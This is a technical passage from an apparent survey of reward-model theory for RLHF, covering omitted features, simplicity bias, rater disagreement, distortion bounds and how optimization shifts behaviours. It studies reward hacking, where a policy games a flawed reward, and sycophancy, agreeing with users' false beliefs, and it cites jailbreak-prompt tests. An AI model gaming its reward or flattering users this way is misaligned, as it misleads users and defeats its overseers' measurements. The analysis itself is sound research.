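In the small-gap formula, a missing feature that is uncorrelated with the kept one doesn't change the kept feature's weight, but with larger gaps it can shrink that weight. Suppose a clearer response has log odds of 1 in its favour when the two responses are equally accurate. Accuracy, which the model leaves out, adds 2 to the log odds in half of the pairs and subtracts 2 in the other half. The clearer response then wins 95% of the votes in the first half and 27% in the second, or 61% overall. That corresponds to log odds of 0.45, so the model learns a weight of 0.45 for clarity instead of 1.

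The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. When one response is much more accurate, the vote is nearly decided and clarity can change the percentage only slightly. Averaging over such pairs makes clarity look less important than it is. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an extreme medical example in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10. The patients' own odds vary so widely that the treated group's overall odds are only about 1.6 times those of the untreated group. Both figures are correct, but the first is the effect on each patient and the second is the difference between the groups. A reward model needs the first kind because it has to measure how much better a response becomes when one feature improves and the rest stay the same.

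Medical statisticians worked out the bias from omitted variables because it affects randomized trials. Randomization makes the treatment independent of everything else about the patients, which prevents this bias in ordinary linear regression but not in logistic regression. Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi derived an approximation for the bias in 1984. When effects are small and outcomes are evenly split, the bias multiplies the treatment's weight by about $1-s^2/4$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the part of the log odds due to the omitted variables. Neuhaus and Jewell later showed, in *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates*, that the direction of the bias depends only on the shape of the curve that links the weighted sum to the probability.

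Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, give a formula that also works for large effects. They assume that the variables are normally distributed and replace the logistic curve with a very similar one, the normal distribution function. In the notation above, with $s$ now the standard deviation of $bo$ among pairs with the same $k$, their result is

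$$w\approx\frac{a+b\,\mathbb{E}[ko]/\mathbb{E}[k^2]}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,s^2}}.$$

The numerator is the small-gap formula and the denominator is the shrinkage. In the length example, length explains a quarter of the variance in accuracy, which leaves $s^2=0.75$. The formula gives a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.20, and solving the exact equation gives 0.17, but the weight still has the wrong sign.

Matthews and Badi checked the formula against simulated trials with two million patients. With a true treatment weight of 0.5 and two strong omitted variables ($s\approx3.5$), the fitted weight was 0.21 and the formula gave 0.22. The 1984 approximation gave −0.97 because it was derived for weak omitted effects. For moderate effects, the new formula was also accurate when the variables were skewed or had heavy tails. More data doesn't correct the shrinkage in the fitted weight. Cologne, Furukawa and colleagues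 simulated studies of radiation and cancer in *Effects of Omitting Non-confounding Predictors From General Relative-Risk Models for Binary Outcomes* (2019). Leaving out a risk factor unrelated to radiation exposure lowered the typical logistic estimate from 0.40 to 0.32, and the size of the study made little difference.

For a reward model, shrinkage is a milder problem than a wrong sign. Under Matthews and Badi's assumptions, all the visible features' weights shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of responses stays the same, and the effect on the policy is the same as lowering the optimization strength. Shrinkage does more harm when the missing feature matters more on some prompts than on others. If answers to factual questions vary widely in accuracy ($s=3$) and answers to casual ones hardly do ($s=0.5$), a model that can adjust its weights to the prompt will give the same gain in clarity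 about half as much reward on factual questions as on casual ones.

The small-gap formula can give the wrong sign when the gaps are large and differ a lot between pairs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs votes on four responses, two with a trait and two without. In pairs with one response of each kind, the average log odds in favor of the trait are +0.32, mainly because one pair splits 98% to 2%. But responses with the trait win only 48% of these comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit matches the win rate, as the previous section showed, so a model whose only feature is the trait gives it a weight of −0.07.

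### What a model with room for one feature keeps

So far, the missing feature was fixed in advance. If the features a model represents are also learned, White's theorem implies that the model drops those whose omission adds least to the average KL divergence.

Suppose 60% of pairs differ only in style, and raters prefer the better style with log odds of 0.5. Another 1% differ only in harm, and raters prefer the harmless response with log odds of 3. The remaining 39% differ in neither, and raters split evenly on them. A model that ignores a feature predicts an even split on pairs that differ only in that feature. The losses below are KL divergences in nats, which are units based on the natural logarithm.

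| | Share of pairs | Log odds | Votes for the better response | Cost of ignoring it, per affected pair | Cost averaged over all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 60% | 0.5 | 62% | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Harm | 1% | 3 | 95% | 0.502 | 0.005 |

Dropping style increases the loss more than three times as much as dropping harm does, so a model that can use only one feature keeps style. It then gives a harmful response and a harmless one the same score if their style is equal.

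This would hold even if raters felt more strongly about harm. Predicting an even split raises the expected loss on a pair by $\ln 2$ (0.693 nats, or one bit) minus the uncertainty that remains in the vote. The increase is largest, at $\ln 2$, when raters are unanimous. Dropping a feature that makes the only difference in a fraction $f$ of pairs therefore raises the average loss by at most $f\ln 2$. For harm, which makes the only difference in 1% of pairs, this ceiling is 0.0069, still well below the 0.018 for style.

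The ceiling holds exactly only if the affected pairs differ in no other feature the model uses. If the harmful response always had the better style, a model that ignored harm would predict a 62% chance that raters choose the harmful response. The loss on a unanimous vote against it would then be 0.97 nats instead of 0.69, but in this example the best fit would still include style rather than harm.

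Log odds measure how consistently raters choose, not how much the choice matters. If 95% of raters reject an answer with an obvious typo and 95% reject one that would poison somebody, the two features have the same log odds, so the loss cannot give the second more weight.

A developer can change which feature the model keeps by choosing different pairs. If harm pairs made up 4% of the data and the others shrank in proportion, dropping harm would raise the loss by 0.020 and dropping style would raise it by 0.018, so the model would keep harm. But the developer would have to know in advance which rare feature to look for.

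The limit of one feature is artificial, since a large network can detect both style and harm. The example applies to real models only to the extent that something else, such as limited data or the way networks train, makes features compete.

### Whether neural reward models behave this way

In theory, a large enough network can capture all the features that matter. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that when a neural network computes the score from a language model's features, a capped version of the KL divergence goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. The theorem requires votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model, a true reward that is a smooth function of those features, and training that gets close to the lowest possible loss.

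The bound shrinks very slowly with more data when there are many features. With the 4,096 features mentioned earlier and typical values for the theorem's two constants (a smoothness of 2 and a regularity of 1), halving the bound would take more than $10^{300}$ times as much data. Real networks may learn much faster than the bound implies, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

Research on simplicity bias casts doubt on the last condition. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest features that reduce the training error. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks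 used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks also ignored the photograph, and several standard remedies did not change this.

By itself, this doesn't show that training misses the best fit, because the digit predicts the class perfectly and ignoring the photograph makes the fit no worse. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarizes a more relevant result from the same study, in which networks also relied on simple features over complex ones when the simple features predicted the labels less well. Training therefore missed a better fit that was available. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a dataset they constructed, that neural networks are biased towards the simpler of two decision boundaries.

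One explanation is gradient starvation. In Bradley-Terry training, the gradient from each pair is scaled by the probability that the model gives to the wrong ranking. This probability starts at 50%. Once an easy feature has produced a score gap of 3 in the right direction, the probability is about 5%, so any harder feature that could have been learned from the same pair gets about a tenth of the original gradient.

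At a gap of 3, a pair in which the easy feature points the wrong way gets 20 times as much weight in the gradient as one in which it points the right way. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this can help a network learn the harder feature. Once the network has used the easy feature to fit the majority, the exceptions dominate the gradient, and a capable network can learn what distinguishes them. If so, simplicity bias may partly result from stopping training too early. A competing explanation, the volume hypothesis, holds that simple solutions take up far more of parameter space, so almost any search finds them first. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* notes in support of this hypothesis that gradient-free training methods also favour simple solutions.

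Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea into a formula that fits well with the KL projection. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data, which has to include a description of the model itself. With $N$ examples, such a learner minimizes

$$\text{length of the model's description}+N\times\text{average KL divergence},$$

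both in bits. As $N$ grows, the second term dominates and the learner approaches the KL projection. With less data, it leaves out any feature whose total saving doesn't cover the cost of describing it.

This gives a reason for style and harm to compete even in a large model. Suppose, for illustration, that each takes 10,000 bits to describe. Style saves 0.026 bits per comparison, so it recovers those bits after about 380,000 comparisons. Harm saves 0.007 bits per comparison and needs about 1.4 million, or a million if raters were unanimous about harm. Harm is probably also harder to recognize than style, so its description would be longer and it would need even more comparisons.

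Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as below or above 5. The networks could use a digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while the watermarks were reliable within the training data but took many examples to learn. As the training set grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted, first from colour to shape. The theory also predicts that still more data can lead networks to use clues like the watermarks, which improve the fit but fail when conditions change. Reaching the KL projection therefore may not be an improvement if the data contain clues that won't hold later.

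The formula describes an ideal learner, and whether networks behave like one is an empirical question. The evidence from coloured digits supports the idea, but that setting is very different from a reward model with billions of parameters, which starts from a language model that already recognizes many features of text. Such a model may need to learn little more to describe harm. That would weaken the competition considerably, which is a good reason not to apply the digit results directly to reward models.

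In *Causal Confusion And Reward Misidentification In Preference-based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and Erickson (2022) trained rewards on preferences in several benchmark tasks. The learned rewards had almost no error on test data similar to the training data but failed on data from a different distribution.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and a random term fixed for each hotel. Seven other fields, including the building's age, were positively correlated with quality in training and negatively correlated with it in the test. If the profiles don't reveal the random term, it is an omitted feature, and the seven fields can serve as a proxy for it. With 500 randomly chosen ties in the training data, the model picked the better hotel in 74.6% of test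 cases. With the 500 ties on which an earlier version of the model had shown the largest preference, it picked the better hotel in 92.1%. So the model could rank hotels well without the seven fields, but ordinary training had not taught it to.

Surface cues often predict raters' choices in ordinary preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) finds that a reward model trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, uses cues of this kind. We would expect this from the omitted-feature formula, but also from simplicity bias. In tests of public reward models, which a later section covers, an older model rewards verbosity, while *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that newer ones can penalize it.

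### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases a general account of reward hacking on the idea that reward models lose information. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while failing at the real task. Under the paper's Proxy Compression Hypothesis, the true objective depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and the reward model compresses them into one score. Responses that differ in important ways can then get the same score. The paper gives the example of a flawed evaluator that can't tell a valid mathematical proof from a fabricated argument.

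The survey uses "survivor features" for traits that still affect the score after compression, such as verbosity and deferential formatting. According to the hypothesis, optimization then amplifies these traits because they are easier to produce than real quality, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other in ways that preserve the evaluator's blind spots. The survey defines these terms and uses them to classify known cases of reward hacking, but it doesn't prove a theorem about which features survive.

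White's theorem partly explains which features a model keeps when it cannot represent them all. If a model cannot represent a feature, it must give the same score to two responses that differ only in that feature. With unlimited data and a fixed limit on what it can represent, the model keeps the features that most reduce the average KL divergence. These tend to be features that differ in many pairs, that raters judge consistently, or that correlate with something the model leaves out.

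The style and harm example doesn't quite match the hypothesis that easily measured traits replace subtle ones, because both features are equally easy to detect and the model leaves out harm only because it is rare. A common feature could survive even if it were hard to measure, as long as the model had room for it. The length example goes further than the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues describe survivor features as traits without a causal connection to success, but a trait can survive with a positive weight even when raters dislike it.

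Training may favor features that are easier to detect, but this remains a conjecture for large reward models. The best fix for a missed feature depends on why the model missed it. If a reward model misses harm because harm is rare in its data, developers should collect more pairs that differ in harm. If it misses harm because style is easier to learn, longer training or pairs in which style and harm conflict may work better. An experiment could separate the two causes by training reward models on text while varying how common a feature is and how hard it is to detect, as Marty and colleagues did with digits.

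## Proofs about the fit when the votes come from people who disagree

A vote can also depend on something outside the responses, such as who cast it. A reward model usually gets the prompt and the responses but not the rater's identity, so it must give one score to a response that some people like and others don't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean any information that affects the votes but isn't an input to the reward model. Besides the rater's identity, this includes the instructions the rater was following, facts only the rater knew, and passing lapses of judgement.

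### Why the fit follows the Borda count

The Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, their average share of wins, when raters see all pairs equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this still holds when the votes depend on hidden context. They assume unlimited votes and a model that can give every response any score. They also add a small penalty on large scores, so that a best fit exists even when some votes are unanimous.

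Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that allows some responses to be more common than others. Suppose both responses in a comparison come independently from a distribution $D$. The Borda score of $y$ is

$$B(y)=\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\text{ beats }z),$$

where a response ties with itself. At the best fit, predicted wins equal actual wins, so

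$$B(y)=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

### A small group with a lot at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few users need the grant badly.

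The table adds our own numbers to this story. Utility is how much a response benefits a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each student always votes for the response with the higher utility, and all three pairs are equally common.

| Response | Utility to high-income students (80%) | Utility to low-income students (20%) | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 80% |
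| Grant information | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Campus visits | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 10% |

Grant information has the highest average utility, but the fit ranks essay tips first. Reading about the grant instead of essay tips lowers a high-income student's utility by 0.1 and raises a low-income student's by 0.9, yet each student has one vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count in effect replaces each person's utilities with percentiles in that person's own distribution. If those utilities are roughly normally distributed, very high and very low ones get less weight than they would in an average. This hurts the low-income students here, but the researchers note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

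The Borda order agrees with the order by average utility if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every response. More exactly, people's deviations from a response's average utility must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. The difference between two deviations must also have a positive probability of being arbitrarily close to zero. Normal and uniform noise both qualify. The student example doesn't meet these conditions, because low-income students value grant information far more than the average student and essay tips far less.

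Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the two orders can differ even when every majority favours the response with the higher average utility, much as in the earlier example with three correct majorities.

Changing the fitting method cannot solve this in general. If the grant information were worth 0.3 to low-income students instead of 1.0, they would cast the same votes, but the average utility of the grant information would be 0.46 and the essay tips would be the best response. No algorithm given only the votes can identify the best response in both cases. With numerical ratings, ordinary least-squares regression converges to the average utility, although in practice people may use the rating scale differently from one another.

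### Near-copies of a response

Near-copies can change the ranking of the students' responses, as an exact copy did in the earlier three-response example. Suppose the students' preferences stay the same, but the pool contains four slightly different versions of the campus-visit response instead of one. Essay tips still win 80% of their comparisons. Grant information loses most of its comparisons with essay tips but wins all of those with the four campus-visit responses, so its average rises from 60% to 84% and the fit ranks it first.

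In this case the copies happen to move the ranking towards average utility. If the grant information were worth only 0.3 to low-income students, the same copies would move the ranking away from average utility.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a response arbitrarily similar to an existing one can change the standard fit's scores by more than a negligible amount. In their case study, a language model wrote answers to "Describe Paris" and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original answers scored romance highest, but one trained after the researchers added near-copies scored art highest.

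Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Adding a near-copy then mostly splits the original's weight between the two and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-copies if similar responses have similar utilities, and in the Paris study its scores barely changed. If the three topics in the student example take up equal shares of the space, the weighted fit puts essay tips back in first place. The ranking no longer depends on the number of copies, but it still isn't the ranking by average utility.

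The mix of responses in the data therefore matters, as well as the choice of raters. Developers usually sample the responses from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues note that such a model tends to give a few answers in many wordings. Exact duplicates are easy to merge, but merging paraphrases requires deciding which differences matter. The weighted fit requires the same decision, because its weights depend on how the developer measures distance between responses. Adding responses from a new model may also change the ranking of the old ones, even if the raters stay the same. Procaccia and colleagues caution that their case study doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

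Raters can exploit the Borda count too. With four campus-visit responses in the pool, the high-income students could bring essay tips back to the top by falsely voting for campus visits over grant information.

Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Essay tips would then come first no matter how many campus-visit responses there were, so the low-income students' preferred response would never come first.

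### How much average utility is lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by distortion, which is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over possible populations. For the students in the table, a policy that always gives essay tips has a ratio of $0.60/0.50=1.2$.

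Their analysis assumes utilities between 0 and 1 and a separate Bradley-Terry model for each person. The log odds that a person votes for one response over another are $\gamma$ times the difference between that person's utilities for the two, with the same $\gamma$ for everyone. (The papers on distortion write $\beta$ for this number, but here $\beta$ is the optimization strength.) At $\gamma=5$, people choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of votes. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with unlimited votes and unrestricted scores, and assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same data distribution.

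Noise in the votes helps here because people make more mistakes when they care less. If the students voted this way with $\gamma=1$, grant information would beat essay tips by 52% to 48%. At $\gamma=10$, essay tips would win with 58%.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person votes only once. Take $\gamma=10$ and a large pool of responses. For 4.8% of people, one special response is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. For everyone else, the special response is worth nothing and the rest are worth 0.01 each. Every pair then splits 50-50, so no method can tell which response is special, although its average utility is five times that of any other. In general, the unavoidable factor is

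$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which is 1.08 at $\gamma=1$, 2.5 at $\gamma=5$ and 5.0 at $\gamma=10$.

A second vote from each person could help, because the 4.8% would almost always choose the special response both times. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each type is. A developer could then optimize average utility or any other measure of welfare.

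Without a KL limit, RLHF moves all of the policy's probability to the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's worst-case distortion is then at least about $\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is large, and never more than the square of the unavoidable factor (the square is 25 at $\gamma=10$). Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, achieves the unavoidable factor with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of the votes, on average, against those of any other allowed policy, without learning a score first.

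### The exponential loss and the 2026 reply

With a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\gamma$. Their proof uses three responses, and we have filled in numbers for $\gamma=10$:

| Response | Utility to 99.9% of people | Utility to 0.1% of people | Average utility | Votes won against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.06% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10% |
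| C | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | – |

Raters choose A over B 73% of the time. But suppose a third option, C, is 2,000 times as common in the data as A or B. Nearly every comparison that involves A or B is then against C, and B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the fit scores B above A.

If the base policy writes A and B equally often and C almost never, a KL budget of $K=\ln 2$ lets the policy move nearly all of its probability to A or to B but hardly any to C. RLHF moves it to B, which has about a hundredth of A's average utility.

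The exponential growth is in $\gamma$, which describes how people vote, not how strongly the policy is optimized. In this example, optimizing harder would help, because with no KL limit the policy would write C, almost everyone's favourite.

The example needs a data distribution that is very different from the base policy. If C were only 1,000 times as common as the others, the fit would rank A above B. Gölz and colleagues pointed to this mismatch themselves and left open what happens without it. (They also found that the distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed $\gamma$, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.)

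*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, answered the open question. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning that the learned scores are capped, and assumes a bound $B$ on the log of the ratio between how often a response appears in the data and how often the base policy writes it. In a "representative regime", the distortion grows in proportion to $\gamma B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the data come from the base policy itself, the distortion is at most a constant times $\gamma$, which is the best possible growth rate. In the three-response example, $B$ is very large because the base policy almost never writes C.

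So the two papers are compatible, and the exponential result depends on where the compared responses come from. A developer who samples them from the base policy avoids it. One who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses has some mismatch, although a summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. RLHF with matched data is "decent" only compared with the best that any method can guarantee from votes, which at $\gamma=10$ is at most a fifth of the best average utility. Both results are for the worst case and don't give the loss in an ordinary population.

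All of these guarantees compare the policy with the best single policy for everyone. A chatbot with some data about its users can do better. If it gave grant information to the low-income students and essay tips to the others, average utility would be 0.68, higher than any single response achieves.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) assume that the developer can observe which groups each user belongs to. Their method uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on votes simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

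### Predicting a spread of scores

If nobody recorded the context, a developer can still look for signs of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The predicted probability that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's normal distribution is higher than one from B's:

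$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Both train by maximum likelihood. The spread represents hidden context, so it need not shrink to zero as votes accumulate.

In the student example with one campus-visit response, everyone prefers grant information to campus visits, while essay tips beat each 80% of the time. The first version can match these votes only by giving essay tips a much wider spread than the other two. A cautious developer could then rank responses by a low percentile of their predicted scores, which would put grant information first. But the model would predict the same spreads if grant information were worth only 0.3 to low-income students, so its spreads can show that essay tips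 divide people, but not how much either group gains or loses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They removed the labels showing which of the two each rater had been asked to choose. They measured hidden context with $r^2$, the share of the variation in predicted scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. In the first version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness votes alone and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, it also fell when the votes were combined, from 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness to 0.41.

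They also gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one response was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Training votes | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
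| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the new models ranked responses by mean score, they put the harmful response first more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from ranking by the 1st percentile, which penalizes responses that score well on one task and badly on the other. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a policy against them.

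A wide spread may mean that raters want different things, that they had different instructions, or that each of them is unsure, and developers can't tell which from the spread alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers read the responses with the widest spreads before deploying a model.

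## Proofs about moderate optimization

A reward model's errors affect users only through a policy optimized against it. Under moderate optimization, whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends on how it correlates with the learned score in the base policy's responses.

### Reweighting the base policy

As the first section noted, the best policy under the KL penalty is the base policy $\pi_0$ reweighted by $e^{\beta r}$. To see why, define for a single prompt

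$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big],$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac1\beta\log Z-\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. So $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy.

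The reweighting multiplies the ratio of response A's probability to response B's by $e^{\beta(r_A-r_B)}$. At $\beta=1$ this factor equals the Bradley-Terry odds that raters prefer A to B. If those odds are four to one, a policy that wrote A and B equally often will write A four times as often as B at $\beta=1$ and 64 times as often at $\beta=3$. A response that the base policy never writes keeps a probability of zero. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate this optimum, so the results below describe ideal training.

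### How much a behaviour changes

Let $g(y)$ measure some behaviour, for example 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia subtract the old average in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and get

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

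This is exact for every $\beta$. The behaviour becomes more common if the base policy's responses that show it tend to have a high weight $e^{\beta r}$.

Under the formula, optimization multiplies the odds of a behaviour that is either present or absent by $m_1/m_0$, the average weight of responses with the behaviour divided by the average weight of those without it. If 10% of responses have the behaviour and their average weight is three times that of the rest, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9 and the share rises to 25%. A ratio of 1,000 takes a behaviour from 0.1% of responses to 50%. Shapira and colleagues remark that a base policy that almost never shows a behaviour is nearly immune to this effect, which is true when the two average weights are similar but not when they differ this much.

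When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,r).$$

Agreement with false beliefs then rises if agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues also show that, at any strength, the rate at which $g$ changes with $\beta$ is $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g,r)$. This covariance is taken over the responses the policy produces at that strength, so it can differ from the initial policy's covariance. If $g$ is the learned score, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative, so the learned score rises throughout ideal training whether or not the responses improve.

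If scores can match the votes exactly, the votes determine the direction of the first small change. The gap in average score between agreeing and correcting responses then equals the average log odds that the agreeing response wins, taken over pairs with one of each. The kind of response that wins most of these votes can still have negative average log odds. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses have log odds of +1 against any correcting response and the other 20% have log odds of −4.5. Agreeing responses win 59% of the votes, but their average log odds are −0.1, so optimization with $\beta$ below about 0.04 makes agreement slightly rarer. A larger $\beta$ makes it more common.

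When no score fits the votes, the sign can be wrong even for tiny $\beta$, as the four-response example in the section on omitted features showed. A bound in the same paper shows that if all the true and predicted vote probabilities on these pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, the fitted gap has the right sign whenever the average log odds exceed 0.33.

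### Best-of-N

Best-of-N means drawing $N$ responses from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest score. Write $U(y)$ for the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $N-1$ draws must all score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. This gives a formula much like the previous one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

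The proof assumes that two draws never tie for first place. Suppose half of the responses score 1, the other half score 0, and $g$ marks the half that score 1. With $N=3$, the formula gives the marked responses a share of 106% instead of the correct 87.5%. Breaking ties at random and defining $U$ accordingly fixes the error. Ties are rare among long responses but common among one-word answers.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Reweighting by $e^{\beta r}$ also uses the size of the gaps between them, so the same reward model's errors can affect the two methods quite differently.

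### When a few high scores reverse the direction

The exponential weight gives more influence to the highest scores as $\beta$ grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of change, which we illustrate with our own numbers. Half of the base policy's responses agree with the user, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user, and of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5.

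| Strength of reweighting | Agreeing responses | Best-of-N | Agreeing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$ | 50% | $N=1$ | 50% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 60% | $N=10$ | 95% |
| $\beta=1$ | 52% | $N=100$ | 61% |
| $\beta=2$ | 3% | $N=1{,}000$ | 0.7% |

Agreeing responses have the higher average score, 1 against 0.05, so agreement rises at first. But the rare corrections that score 5 eventually outweigh everything else, and agreement falls. Best-of-N raises agreement much further before this reversal because it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. Agreement returns to 50% at about 140 draws.

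The reversal is beneficial here, but it could also be harmful. If the labels were swapped, so that the rare high scorers were the agreeing responses, weak optimization would make agreement rarer and strong optimization would make it almost universal. A developer who stopped measuring at $\beta=0.5$ would wrongly predict that further optimization would keep reducing agreement.

### A guarantee for the first step

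If two conditions hold, a misspecified reward model can't send the policy in a bad direction from the start, at least by the raters' own standard. We derived this guarantee ourselves from the formulas above.

The first condition is that both responses in each pair come independently from the base policy. The second is that the model class allows rescaling, so if it contains a score $r$, it also contains $c\,r$ for $c$ near 1. The class can otherwise be as limited as one likes, even using only response length.

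Let $r$ be the best fit in the class with unlimited votes, let $y$ and $z$ be the two responses, and write $d=r(y)-r(z)$. Since no rescaling improves the fit, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to $c$ is zero at $c=1$, which means

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P(y\text{ beats }z)-\sigma(d)\big)\,d\,\big]=0.$$

The average of $d$ is zero because the two responses come from the same distribution. We can therefore replace $P$ by $P-\tfrac12$ and $\sigma(d)$ by $\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$ without changing the equation:

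$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P(y\text{ beats }z)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\,\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\,\big].$$

On the right, $\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$ always has the same sign as $d$, so the average can't be negative. On the left, averaging over the opponent turns $P$ into the Borda score $B$, the response's average win rate against the base policy. The terms with $r(y)$ and $r(z)$ each contribute one covariance, so

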